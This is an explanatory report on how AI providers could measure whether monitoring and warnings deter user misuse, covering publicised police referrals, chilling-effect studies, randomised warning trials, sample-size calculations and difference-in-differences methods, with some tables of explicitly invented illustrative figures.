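Researchers can observe how beliefs change after a penalty is publicised, because the news arrives on a known date even if the monitoring stays the same. Two reports that Anthropic made to police in 2026 received this kind of publicity.

In the first, a Claude user wrote one Friday in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by 4 September he had not been arrested or charged, according to Brinsa. The journalist Daniel Boguslaw adds that Anthropic refused to show police the messages, citing its internal policy.

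The second is the Florida case, which became national news in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reports that the woman allegedly wrote on 26 September that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, Anthropic's reviewers read them and contacted law enforcement, and court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September. The sheriff used the arrest to warn other users that they "are never truly anonymous". The woman said she used AI like a diary, and Wilkins describes her as apparently unaware that Anthropic's staff could read what she wrote. If that is right, the threat of prosecution could not have deterred her.

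The public record covers the first half of the chain much better than the second.

| Step | What the coverage documents | What someone could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring exists | Anthropic reported both users; software and reviewers caught the Florida messages | The share of similar threats that Anthropic notices and reports |
| Users hear of it | Local and national news stories | The share of Claude users who can describe either case without a prompt |
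| They expect detection | No figures | Answers to the "100 people" question before and after the news |
| They change behaviour | No figures | The share of users who write threats or attempt fraud, according to a frozen detector |

DuckDuckGo's survey ended in June, before either case, so it offers a rough baseline. Repeating it with the same wording would show whether more people now know that staff can read their chats, if the company published that answer separately. It would not show which event they had learned it from. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes another August case, in which OpenAI told the FBI about a man's alleged plan to kill his ex-girlfriend. By October, Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted at least three such conversations that had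 reached police since August. OpenAI had also loosened its referral criteria earlier in the year.

News of an arrest may have only a tiny effect on users' average estimate of the chance of detection. If 10% of users hear the news and raise their estimate by 10 percentage points, the average rises by only 1 point. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, a survey needs about 14,000 people before the news and another 14,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Comparing people who heard the story with people who didn't requires a smaller sample but is less trustworthy, because those who follow AI news probably had different beliefs to begin with. Researchers could make a better comparison by surveying Claude users around Lee County, where a local station broke the story, and in similar parts of the country that heard less about it.

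People may also draw the wrong lesson from these cases for reducing misuse. The published accounts describe threats and mention no requests for prohibited help, so they don't describe misuse attempts in the sense used here. Someone planning a fraud could read about both cases and reasonably draw no conclusion about whether fraud is monitored.

New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a man near Seoul, frustrated with Claude's answers, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters, apparently as a joke. Anthropic told the FBI, which told the Korean police. They searched his home on 2 December, found nothing hazardous and closed the case. According to the Chinese newspaper Global Times, in *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026), he had sent the message on 24 November and police traced him through his IP address. Readers of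 these reports might well decide that the company can identify them. But most of them don't misuse AI, so if they became more careful, they would only be holding back bad jokes and private thoughts.

### When lawful users are the ones who stop

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they are, or think they are, under surveillance. The best-known measurements of this effect followed June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from major internet companies. The news changed people's beliefs about surveillance much more suddenly than it changed the surveillance itself.

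Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined monthly page views for 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. The topics came from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Penney compared views after June 2013 with the earlier trend. Views immediately fell by roughly 20%, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Comparison articles on less sensitive subjects didn't show the same change.

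The main weakness is that readership of terrorism articles rises and falls with the news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 gave people a reason to read about bombs shortly before the revelations, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. A single article can also distort the results for a small set. Readership of the article on Hamas jumped during the Gaza conflict of November 2012, so Penney repeated the analysis without it. The fall remained, but its size depends on which articles are included.

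In an early version of *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. They paid people to rate how likely each term was to get a searcher into trouble with the US government, and how embarrassing it would be if a friend found out about the search. They then compared how searches for high-rated and low-rated terms changed after June 2013. In the United States, searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 2 points on Google's 0-to-100 index. A later version with 41 countries found that searches on health topics fell as well.

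This comparison is stronger than Penney's in one respect, because the less sensitive terms show what would have happened to searches in general. But Google's index measures a term's share of all searches, scaled to its own peak, so it can fall even when the number of searches for that term doesn't. The ratings also came from paid online workers, who may not see a term the way people who search for it do.

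The two results are hard to compare, because one counts visits and the other uses an index. But 2 points is a small change, and it followed very wide publicity. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2015, 87% of American adults had heard of the government's surveillance programmes, and 34% of those had taken at least one step to hide information from the government. Anthropic's police reports have had far less attention, so a similar study of Claude users would probably find a smaller average effect.

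Neither study could identify who had stopped. Almost everyone who reads an encyclopaedia article about al-Qaeda is a student, a journalist or just curious, so a 20% fall among such readers is evidence of a chilling effect but provides almost no evidence about terrorists' behaviour.

There is less evidence on chatbot users, and most of it is self-reported. Some participants in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) feared that a chatbot might flag their conversations about abortion or that the government might subpoena them, and they often avoided the subject. By contrast, most participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) had done nothing to protect their privacy, though a few avoided voice conversations for fear of revealing too much. Neither study measures how much people reduced their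 use after learning of monitoring. Together, they suggest that any chilling effect will be concentrated in a few subjects and that a provider that looks only at total traffic will miss it.

Some of that lost use is valuable. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that fear of coercive intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. If a person in crisis stopped confiding in a chatbot, the provider would record fewer alarming messages even though the person was no safer.

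### Telling the two groups apart

Queries about weapons, drugs, hacking and fraud could fall by 20% after a provider announces new monitoring, even if the announcement deters no attempts at misuse.

| Sensitive queries per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From lawful users | 95,000 | 75,000 | 21% fall |
| Misuse attempts | 5,000 | 5,000 | None |
| Total | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20% fall |

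The lawful queries might come from novelists, nurses and security staff. The overall change is an average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

−20% = 0.95 × (−21%) + 0.05 × 0%

The provider can tell from the total alone that at least 15,000 of the 20,000 missing queries were lawful, because stopping every misuse attempt would have reduced the total by only 5%. The same reasoning applies whenever sensitive queries fall by more than misuse could account for.

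Keeping the detector unchanged doesn't solve the problem, because many of its false alarms come from lawful queries on sensitive subjects. If it flags 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful queries in this example, its flags fall from 9,250 to 8,250, an 11% drop that the provider might attribute to deterrence.

To separate the groups, reviewers can read random samples of sensitive queries from both months without knowing which month each query came from. In this example, they would find that misuse rose from 5% to 6.25% of sensitive queries. Multiplying these rates by the monthly totals gives 5,000 attempts in each month. But with samples of 2,000 queries per month, the margin of error on the change is about 1,300 attempts, so attempts could still have fallen by a quarter. Reducing the margin to 500 takes about 13,000 queries from each month. Reviewers will also misjudge some queries,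 since a novelist and a murderer may ask about a poison's lethal dose in much the same way.

Another check is to count questions about private subjects that break no rules, such as sexually transmitted infections, debt or divorce. If these fall by as much as requests for phishing messages, users have probably become nervous about anyone reading their chats. If only the phishing requests fall, deterrence is a better explanation, although people who test their own company's defences may also have stopped asking for such messages.

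Finally, the provider can follow groups of accounts that it defined before the announcement. One group might be hospitals and security firms whose identity it has verified, and another might be accounts that had been warned for fraud but still had access. The provider has to define these groups using only earlier behaviour. If it sorted accounts by what they did afterwards, a fraudster who stopped would count as a lawful user, and the fraud group would leave out the people whom monitoring had deterred.

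## Randomised experiments with warnings, notices and monitoring

When a provider tracks groups of accounts before and after an announcement, any change in their behaviour may be due to something else that happened in the same weeks. The provider can remove much of this doubt by choosing at random which accounts see the announcement.

If a computer randomly picks half of 100,000 new accounts and shows them a notice about fraud reviews, each half will contain nearly the same mix of fraudsters and other users. The selection bias in the earlier equation is then zero on average, so the difference between the halves estimates the effect of the notice. Both halves also use the same model over the same period, so a news story or a software update should affect them alike.

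Random assignment also makes it easier to count misuse. If the provider runs the same unchanged detector over both groups and reviewers remove the false alarms, a detector that misses half of all fraud attempts will miss half in each group, and the percentage difference between the groups will still be right. Concealment remains a problem, because the notice may lead people to disguise their requests.

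### What a provider can randomise

| What varies | Example | What it can show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a notice | Some new users read that staff review suspected fraud, while others see only the usual terms | Whether telling people about monitoring changes what they attempt | Very few people in either group would have attempted fraud |
| Warning after a first flag | Some flagged users get a warning, while others get only the usual refusal | Whether a warning prevents a second attempt | The result covers only people the detector caught |
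| Intensity of review | Reviewers check a quarter of one group's flags and all of another's | Whether a higher real risk deters | Users can't see the difference and learn of it slowly, if at all |
| Order of rollout | Each week, chance decides which organisations get new monitoring next | The effect of the monitoring while others wait | The comparison ends when the last organisation joins |

If an experiment varies the intensity of review, reviewers will confirm more misuse in the group where they check more flags. The provider therefore has to count misuse by a separate process that examines both groups equally, such as reading random samples of sessions. More review also leads to more bans, which prevent later attempts by removing users rather than deterring them.

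None of these designs requires the provider to let some users obtain dangerous help, which would be indefensible. The provider keeps the same refusals and filters for everyone, and it reports imminent threats to the police whichever group the person is in. It can still measure attempted misuse, because blocked attempts count too. The notices must also be true, so a provider that promises to review every flag must do so.

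As with the fraud notice discussed earlier, a trial of a notice or warning measures only the extra effect of that notice or warning, not the effect of having monitoring at all.

### Decoy websites

The closest randomised trials come from Australia, where Jeremy Prichard of the University of Tasmania and his colleagues tested warnings on men looking for pornography. They built a working fitness website called GetFit, attracted young men to it through social media, and placed a fake advert on it for "barely legal" pornography. For legal and ethical reasons, they used this type of pornography in place of child sexual abuse material. Visitors who clicked the advert either went straight to the landing page of a fake pornography site or first saw a full-screen warning. The researchers recorded who then clicked "enter", which led only to a maintenance message.

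The first trial, reported in *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021), randomly assigned 419 visitors to five groups. Of the 100 who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter, compared with about 50% of the 81 who read that police may obtain IP addresses to track users, and 48% of the 99 who read that viewing the material may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. The other two groups, of 74 and 65 people, read about possible harm to viewers or to the women shown.

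The tracking message, which resembles a monitoring notice, cut attempts by nearly a third. But 62% of people tried to enter after the less effective of the two harm messages, which didn't mention the police. That is about 11 percentage points more than after the tracking message, with a margin of error of about 16 points, so fear of the police may have added nothing. Reliably detecting a difference between 50% and 60% would take about 385 people in each group.

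For the second trial, reported in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) advertised a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The warning, endorsed by Australia's online safety regulator, stated that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18. One version added a short animation of a man uploading an image and being arrested.

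| | No warning | Text warning | Text and animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the advert | 102 | 177 | 249 |
| Reached the landing page | 96 | 98 | 117 |
| Clicked "enter" | 61 | 76 | 94 |
| Share of those who clicked the advert | 60% | 43% | 38% |

The text warning reduced attempts by 17 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 29. The animation made no significant difference.

The uneven sizes of the groups are a concern. Prichard and colleagues attribute them to an algorithm that made each assignment independently and so didn't guarantee equal numbers. That would explain small differences, but if each group was equally likely, chance would produce a split as uneven as 102, 177 and 249 less than once in a trillion trials. Perhaps the software favoured some groups, which would be harmless. It would be more serious if some groups lost a larger share of people from the records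 than others, for instance when the researchers deleted repeated IP addresses, because the groups might then no longer be comparable.

The warned groups also had two chances to leave, at the warning and at the landing page, while the others had only one. 45% of those who saw the text warning left at that point, but some of them might have left at any extra screen. If a blank screen would have turned away one in seven of those who otherwise clicked "enter", the unwarned figure would fall from 60% to 51%, and the wording of the warning would account for only about 8 points of the 17-point difference.

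The third trial bears more directly on whether fear matters. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) assigned 474 men to no message, a deterrent message with an image, or one of two therapeutic messages, one with an image and one without. About three-quarters of the control group tried to enter, compared with 35% of those who saw the deterrent message. The deterrent message therefore cut the share who tried to enter by roughly half, though its published odds ratio of 5.02 could be misread as a fivefold effect.

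The therapeutic message without an image brought the figure down to about 40%. Its 5-point difference from the deterrent message has a margin of error of about 12 points, so an offer of help may have worked as well as a threat. The offer might have worked partly as a threat, since it suggests to visitors that someone has noticed what they are looking for. The odds ratios imply that about 73 of the 100 controls tried to enter, as in the first trial. If the two trials shared a control group, they are less independent than they appear.

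CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database of programme evaluations, rates these warnings "Effective" at reducing access to child sexual exploitation material. That rating is too generous, because the trials measured clicks on fake sites that offered other material. Visitors to the "barely legal" site believed it showed adults, so some of those who turned back were probably giving up lawful viewing, a chilling effect. The researchers also could not see whether people who left went to a different pornography site.

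### Fear, information, friction and help

A single warning can frighten people, inform them of a rule, interrupt them and offer them help, but only the first effect is deterrence. To separate these effects, a trial needs a group that sees a neutral screen that takes as long to dismiss but mentions no rule, reviewer or penalty.

Interruption alone can have about as large an effect as monitoring is expected to have. In a Twitter experiment, *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), people about to post something offensive saw a prompt asking them to reconsider. They cancelled 9% of these tweets and revised 22%, and they posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than people who saw no prompt. The starting estimate for monitoring on a chatbot, based on street cameras, was a 9% fall in misuse. A provider that compared a pop-up monitoring notice with no pop-up could easily mistake the effect of the interruption for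 the effect of monitoring.

Requests and practical obstacles can also reduce unwanted AI use. In an experiment reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), about 30% of online workers used a language model to write summaries when they had no instructions about it. Asking them not to, and making it harder by measures such as disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half, without any monitoring. The result may not extend to serious misuse, because these workers had little at stake, and a person who wants to defraud a pensioner already knows that the company would disapprove.

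The best example of a neutral message comes from Ahmia, a search engine for sites on the Tor network, which hides its users' identities. Ahmia blocks searches for child sexual abuse material and shows a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the warning with a neutral description of the programme. On seven days, the site chose one of the nine messages at random each time it showed a warning, which it did 162,873 times. People clicked the help link after 12.17% of the neutral messages. Every other message drew clicks more often, and one about harm to children increased the odds of a click by 76%.

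The click rate rose from 8.73% before the campaign to 15.67%. About half of that rise came with the neutral message, which had no persuasive wording. Ó Ciardha and colleagues tentatively attribute that half to the new page layout. Without the neutral message, they might have credited the wording with the whole rise.

None of the messages detectably changed how often people made banned searches, including one that mentioned arrest. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because Tor makes threats of arrest less credible and most of the searches counted may have come before the person saw that day's message. On most days, Ahmia also showed everyone the same message and changed it the next day, so one person could see a threat on Monday and an offer of help on Tuesday. Ahmia keeps no record of individual users, whereas an AI provider can follow an account over time and check whether a warned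 user tries again.

A provider that warns everyone at once learns even less, because it has no unwarned group for comparison. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, reports that searches for illegal images on Pornhub's UK site stopped in 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning. Some people would have stopped anyway, as 27% of the unwarned visitors did in Prichard's first trial. In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a non-randomised comparison and estimated that a revised warning reduced repeat searches by 3.8 percentage points more than the old one.

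Effects can also fade. *Short of Suspension* (Yildirim and colleagues, 2021) tested warning Twitter users that hateful language could get them suspended. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021), politely worded warnings reduced such language by 15% to 20%, but the effect was gone a month later. A one-week follow-up would have greatly overstated the lasting benefit.

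### Hackers and taxpayers

Warnings might be less likely to deter people who have already started misusing a system. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon et al., 2014) reports two experiments with decoy computers set up for hackers to break into, 86 in one and 502 in the other. Some of the computers showed intruders a warning banner. The banner did not make them leave at once or reduce the number of break-ins, but it shortened their visits. It shortened repeated intrusions less on computers with more bandwidth, which suggests that people accept more risk for a more useful target.

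Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when people limit an offence to reduce the risk of getting caught. Shorter intrusions are not always less harmful, since someone who steals a password file in two minutes does as much harm as someone who takes an hour. *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of a message about surveillance that measured whether the intruder typed any commands, which is more informative than duration. The equivalent for a chatbot is to record what people ask for as well as how long they stay.

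The strongest evidence that people respond to the chance of detection itself comes from research on tax. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves, and varied the audit probability stated in the letters.

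Kleven and colleagues found that the letters led people to report more income, and that the effect grew with the stated probability of an audit. This growth is hard to explain by interruption or a reminder of the rules, because both were present in every letter. People who had been audited also reported substantially more income the following year, apparently because the audit raised their estimate of the risk.

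An AI company could copy this design by telling different users different review rates and then reviewing at those rates. The effect would probably be smaller, because the Danish tax authority knows who every taxpayer is and can collect what they owe, while a banned chatbot user may lose only an account that takes a few minutes to replace.

### How many users a trial needs

A trial should be large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect that matters. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and accept a 5% risk of a false positive if it isn't. If p₁ is the share of people who attempt misuse in one group and p₂ the share in the other, the number needed in each group is about:

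n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a warning that cuts repeat attempts from 30% to 24% of flagged users, the calculation is:

7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.1824) / 0.06² ≈ 855

| Who is in the trial | Share attempting misuse without the message | Share with it | Fall | Users per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.10% | 0.08% | 20% | 352,000 |
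| All users | 0.10% | 0.091% | 9% | 1,847,000 |
| Flagged users | 30% | 24% | 20% | 855 |
| Flagged users | 30% | 27.3% | 9% | 4,393 |

The trial of all users has to be about 400 times larger because almost nobody in it would misuse the service. In a group of 352,000 people with a misuse rate of 0.10%, only 352 attempt misuse, and the trial has to distinguish that number from 282 in the other group.

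Detector errors increase the number of users each trial needs. If the detector misses half of all attempts, the recorded rates fall to 0.05% and 0.04%, and each group needs about 705,000 users. In the smaller trial, if half of the flagged users were innocent and never triggered another flag, the rates would fall to 15% and 12%, and each group would need 2,031 people instead of 855. Reviewers can prevent this by confirming each flag before the person enters the trial.

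The smaller trial measures specific deterrence, among people the provider has already caught once, so it can't replace the larger one. A general notice might work better on people who have never tried to misuse the system, or it might do nothing because they never read it.

### Keeping the groups apart

Users can tell each other about a striking notice or post a screenshot of it on a forum. If people in the comparison group learn of the notice and change their behaviour, the trial will underestimate its effect. Suppose a warning cuts repeat attempts from 30% to 24%, but a third of the comparison group hears about it and responds in the same way. That group's rate falls to 28%, and the measured effect shrinks from 6 points to 4. Detecting this smaller effect takes 1,882 people per group.

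In a workplace, where colleagues share an office and sometimes an account, it makes more sense to assign whole organisations to one message or the other. The price is a larger sample, because people in the same organisation tend to behave alike. The number of users rises by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of trial participants per organisation, and ρ measures how alike participants in the same organisation are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With 20 participants per organisation and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. This raises the number of people needed in each group from 855 to 1,667, drawn from about 84 organisations. Adding organisations helps much more than adding people from the same organisations.

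People with several accounts cause a worse problem, because they can make a useless notice look effective. Suppose each group contains 300 people who would make one attempt each, and the notice deters none of them, but 60 of those who see it make their attempt from a second account instead. If half of these second accounts were randomly assigned to the comparison group, the provider would record 270 attempts in the notice group and 330 in the other. It would report an 18% fall even though the total number of attempts hadn't changed.

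The provider should therefore assign people instead of accounts. Before the trial, it can link accounts that share a payment card, phone number or device and show them all the same message. If it links another account to someone later, it should count that account's attempts towards the person's original group. It will still miss some links, as OpenAI did when it was late to discover the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account. The decoy trials had the same weakness. Prichard and colleagues removed repeated IP addresses, but a man who clicked the advert at home and again at work would have entered the trial twice, perhaps in different groups.

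### A trial for AI users

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI users to different notices about monitoring and then measured misuse. Some recent studies have used similar methods. *Safety Nudges* (2026) used a browser extension to test warnings about chatbot risks on people who already used ChatGPT or Claude, which shows that outside researchers can change what users see without the company's help. But the participants were paid volunteers who knew they were in a study, and few people would plan a fraud under those conditions. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) gave some volunteers a notice about AI detection, but they also knew they were in an experiment, so the study could measure only the notice's additional effect.

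A provider is in a much better position because it can test messages on people who have just attempted misuse. The bank impersonation example would suit a first trial. The trial would enrol personal users after reviewers confirmed their first request for a message impersonating a bank, provided the chatbot would ordinarily refuse the request and the user would not be banned. It would exclude anyone linked to an organised fraud ring or an imminent threat. The next time each participant opened the chatbot, they would see one of five messages, chosen at random. The results in the last column below are invented.

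| Message | What it adds | Share who try again within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond the earlier refusal | 30% |
| A screen asking the user to click to continue | Interruption | 28% |
| The same screen with a reminder that impersonating a bank breaks the rules | Information | 27% |
| The reminder plus a link to free debt advice | An offer of help | 26% |
| The reminder plus a statement that staff reviewed the request and will close the account if it happens again | A threat | 24% |

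A provider that tested only the first and last messages would report a 20% fall and probably credit all of it to deterrence. Testing all five would show that the threat accounts for 3 of the 6 points (27% to 24%), and interruption and the reminder for the rest. The 3 points may understate deterrence a little, because a reminder that appears after a fraud request suggests that somebody noticed the request.

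Detecting the difference between 27% and 24% takes 3,306 people in each group, or 16,530 across the five groups. If a service has 10 million users, 0.10% of them ask for such a message each month and the provider catches half, it will find about 5,000 people a month, so enrolment would take more than three months. The provider should name this one comparison as the main result before it starts, because testing every pair of messages would involve ten comparisons, each of which could produce a false positive.

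The main outcome would be whether a person asks for such a message again within 90 days, from any linked account. Reviewers would judge the requests without knowing which group the person was in. Everyone would keep access until a second attempt, after which the provider would close the account, in every group. The bans couldn't be mistaken for deterrence, because the trial counts only whether someone tries again and a ban comes after that. The 90-day period leaves time to see whether any effect fades, as happened on Twitter.

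Everyone assigned to a message should stay in the analysis, including those who ignore it. This matters most when the message offers help. In *Taming toxic talk*, an experiment with 893 participants, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited people who had recently posted toxic comments on Reddit to talk with a rehabilitative chatbot. People who accept such an invitation are probably more ready to change than those who don't, so comparing them with everyone else would make the help look more effective than it is.

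Three further measurements would help explain the result. A short survey can show whether the threat raised people's estimate of the chance of detection. A second detector that is better at spotting disguised requests can show whether the threatened group simply hid its attempts. A count of ordinary conversations can show whether people also gave up lawful use. Someone who leaves the service will count as not having tried again, even though they may be writing the same message with another company's model.

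The provider could also borrow from the Danish experiment by splitting the last group in two. It would tell one half that staff will check all of their flagged conversations over the next 90 days, tell the other half that staff will check a quarter, and then do so. Researchers would read the unchecked conversations only after the 90 days. A larger fall in misuse among users told that all would be checked would be good evidence of deterrence, because both halves would read almost the same words. The split would need its own sample-size calculation, since the effects of two threats are likely to differ less than the effects of a threat and a reminder.

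A trial of this size would be informative even if the threat had no effect. With 3,306 people in each group, the margin of error on the main comparison is about 2 percentage points. If the reminder and the threat led to the same rate of repeat attempts, the provider could conclude that threatening people it had already caught deters at most about one in thirteen of those who would otherwise try again. The provider should commit to publishing the result before it is known.

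## Comparing changes over time when nothing can be randomised

Providers often tighten monitoring right after an incident, or for a whole product at once, without running a trial. An analyst can still estimate the effect if similar users went without the change. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unmonitored comparison group from the change in the monitored group over the same period.

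### Subtracting one change from another

Suppose a provider sells two similar subscription plans and extends its monitoring to one of them. It counts misuse attempts on both plans using the same detector throughout.

| Misuse attempts per 100,000 sessions | Month before | Month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan with extended monitoring | 50 | 35 | −15 |
| Plan with no change | 48 | 44 | −4 |
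| Difference-in-differences | | | −11 |

Misuse on the monitored plan fell from 50 to 35, or by 30%. But it also fell by 4 on the other plan, so it would probably have fallen to 46 on the monitored plan without monitoring. The fall from 46 to 35, about 24%, is the better estimate of monitoring's effect.

This calculation relies on parallel trends, the assumption that misuse on the two plans would have changed by the same amount without the new monitoring. The plans can start with different levels of misuse. In the earlier example of selection bias, risky accounts would have made 10 more attempts per hundred users than other accounts even without monitoring. Difference-in-differences removes that bias if the gap would have stayed at 10, but not if it was already growing or shrinking.

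The analyst also has to decide whether "alike" means changing by the same amount or by the same proportion. If the comparison plan had fallen from 96 to 88, subtracting 8 from the monitored plan's starting rate would give an expected rate of 42 and an effect of 17%. But 96 to 88 is the same proportional fall as 48 to 44, so applying that proportion would give an effect of 24% again. The two methods give similar results when the groups start at similar levels, which is a good reason to choose a comparison group with a starting rate close to the monitored plan's.

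Analysts usually make the calculation with a regression, which can handle many groups and months. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, give the standard form:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + β × (monitoredᵢ × afterₜ) + εᵢₜ

Y is the misuse rate of group i in month t. αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between groups, φₜ accounts for anything that affects all groups in a given month, and ε is what remains. The two terms in brackets equal 1 for the monitored group after the change and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect, which here is −11. If Y is instead the logarithm of the misuse rate, β is −0.27, and exp(−0.27) − 1 gives the 24% fall.

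With a million sessions a month on each plan, the estimate of −11 has a margin of error of about 8 from chance alone, so the true effect could be anywhere from −19 to −3.

### Checking the months before

The analyst can check whether the plans moved in parallel before the change, but cannot observe whether they would have stayed parallel without it. An event study checks the earlier trends by estimating a separate effect for every month, relative to the last month before the change. The figures below for the earlier months are also invented.

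| Month | Monitored plan | Other plan | Gap | Gap minus the gap in month −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 54 | 50 | 4 | +2 |
| −3 | 49 | 50 | −1 | −3 |
| −2 | 52 | 48 | 4 | +2 |
| −1 | 50 | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| +1 | 35 | 44 | −9 | −11 |

The last column should stay near zero before the change and move away from it afterwards, as it does here. Checking that none of the earlier estimates is statistically significant is a weak test of whether the trends are parallel, though many analysts stop there. With a million sessions a month on each plan, this test would detect a real shift of 5 points between two months only about one time in five, and a shift that size could account for almost half of the apparent effect.

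Another problem arises if analysts go ahead only when the earlier trends look parallel in the test, because chance has then helped to select the data they analyse. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) cites several papers showing that ordinary confidence intervals are not reliable after this kind of selection.

In 2023 the economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed a better approach, working out how far from parallel the trends would have to be to overturn the result. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) formally sets out one version, in which the analyst assumes that the departure from parallel trends after the change is at most M times the largest departure before it. In the example, the gap between the plans moved by −5, +5 and −2 in the months before the change, so the largest departure is 5.

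| M | Rate on the monitored plan without new monitoring | Fall due to monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exactly parallel) | 46 | 24% |
| 1 | 41 to 51 | 15% to 31% |
| 2 | 36 to 56 | 3% to 38% |

Above an M of 2.2 (11 ÷ 5), the range includes zero. These ranges don't account for chance, and doing so would bring zero into the range even at an M of 1. So a result that looked statistically significant would no longer be significant after allowing for a disturbance as large as one the plans had been through a few months earlier. The provider would need more sessions or more months of data to make a stronger claim.

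Studies of AI products already use this method. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), which examines Google and Reddit, plots how the confidence intervals for daily Reddit comments change as M rises. It defines the breakdown value as the largest M at which the interval still excludes zero. If a provider reported this value, readers could judge whether a disturbance of that size was likely.

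The other main version suits groups whose rates were already moving apart or closer together. Suppose the gap had shrunk from 8 to 6, 4 and 2. If that trend had continued in a straight line, the gap would have reached 0 the next month, and the monitored plan would have had a rate of 44 instead of 46. The estimated fall would then be 20%. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) explains that M is zero when the trend stays straight, and that larger values allow it to bend. If the gap could miss the line by up to 3 points either way, the estimated fall would be between 15% and 26%.

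### When everyone gets the monitoring at once

If a provider changes monitoring for all its users on the same day, it has no comparison group. It can still use an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after the change with the continuation of the earlier trend:

Yₜ = a + b × t + c × afterₜ + d × (months since the change) + eₜ

Here b is the trend before the change, c is any sudden jump, and d is the change in slope. Deterrence could show up in c or d. A well-publicised announcement might cause a jump, while the slope would change if users learned about monitoring from experience.

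Suppose misuse had been falling by 2 per 100,000 sessions each month and stood at 50 just before the change. Six months later it is 35, a 30% fall. The old trend would have brought the rate down to 38, so only the further drop from 38 to 35, about 8%, can be attributed to monitoring.

The method needs many observations before the change, partly to separate a trend from seasonal ups and downs. It also assumes that nothing else happened at about the same time, which analysts cannot check from the data. Even an imperfect comparison series helps, which is why Penney's study of Wikipedia readers also tracked articles on less sensitive subjects. Without one, the result is best treated as a lead to follow up.

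### Ways to get the wrong answer

**Regression to the mean.** Providers tend to add monitoring after a bad month, and a better month usually follows whatever they do. If misuse averages 40 per 100,000 sessions but varies between 30 and 50, a provider that acts after a month at 50 can expect about 40 the next month. It would report a 20% fall even if the monitoring did nothing. A comparison group corrects for this only if it had a similar spike. Otherwise, the analyst should leave the spike out of the baseline and use the average of a longer earlier period.

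If new monitoring starts when a new model launches, a before-and-after study cannot separate their effects on misuse. The new model can attract different users, refuse different requests and make some kinds of misuse more rewarding. Anthropic's data retention rule has this problem because it covers only the company's most capable models. A good comparison group would get the same model on the same day without the new monitoring.

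**Anticipation.** Users may react before monitoring starts. Suppose the provider announces monitoring a month ahead, and misuse drops from 50 to 42 during that month and then to 35 once monitoring begins. An analyst who takes 42 as the baseline and subtracts 4 for the general decline would expect 38, and so would find a fall of only 8%, because most of the deterrence has already happened. The announcement is usually the better starting date for measuring deterrence. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) derives bounds that allow for early reactions and non-parallel trends together, and gives a procedure for changes that have a clear announcement window.

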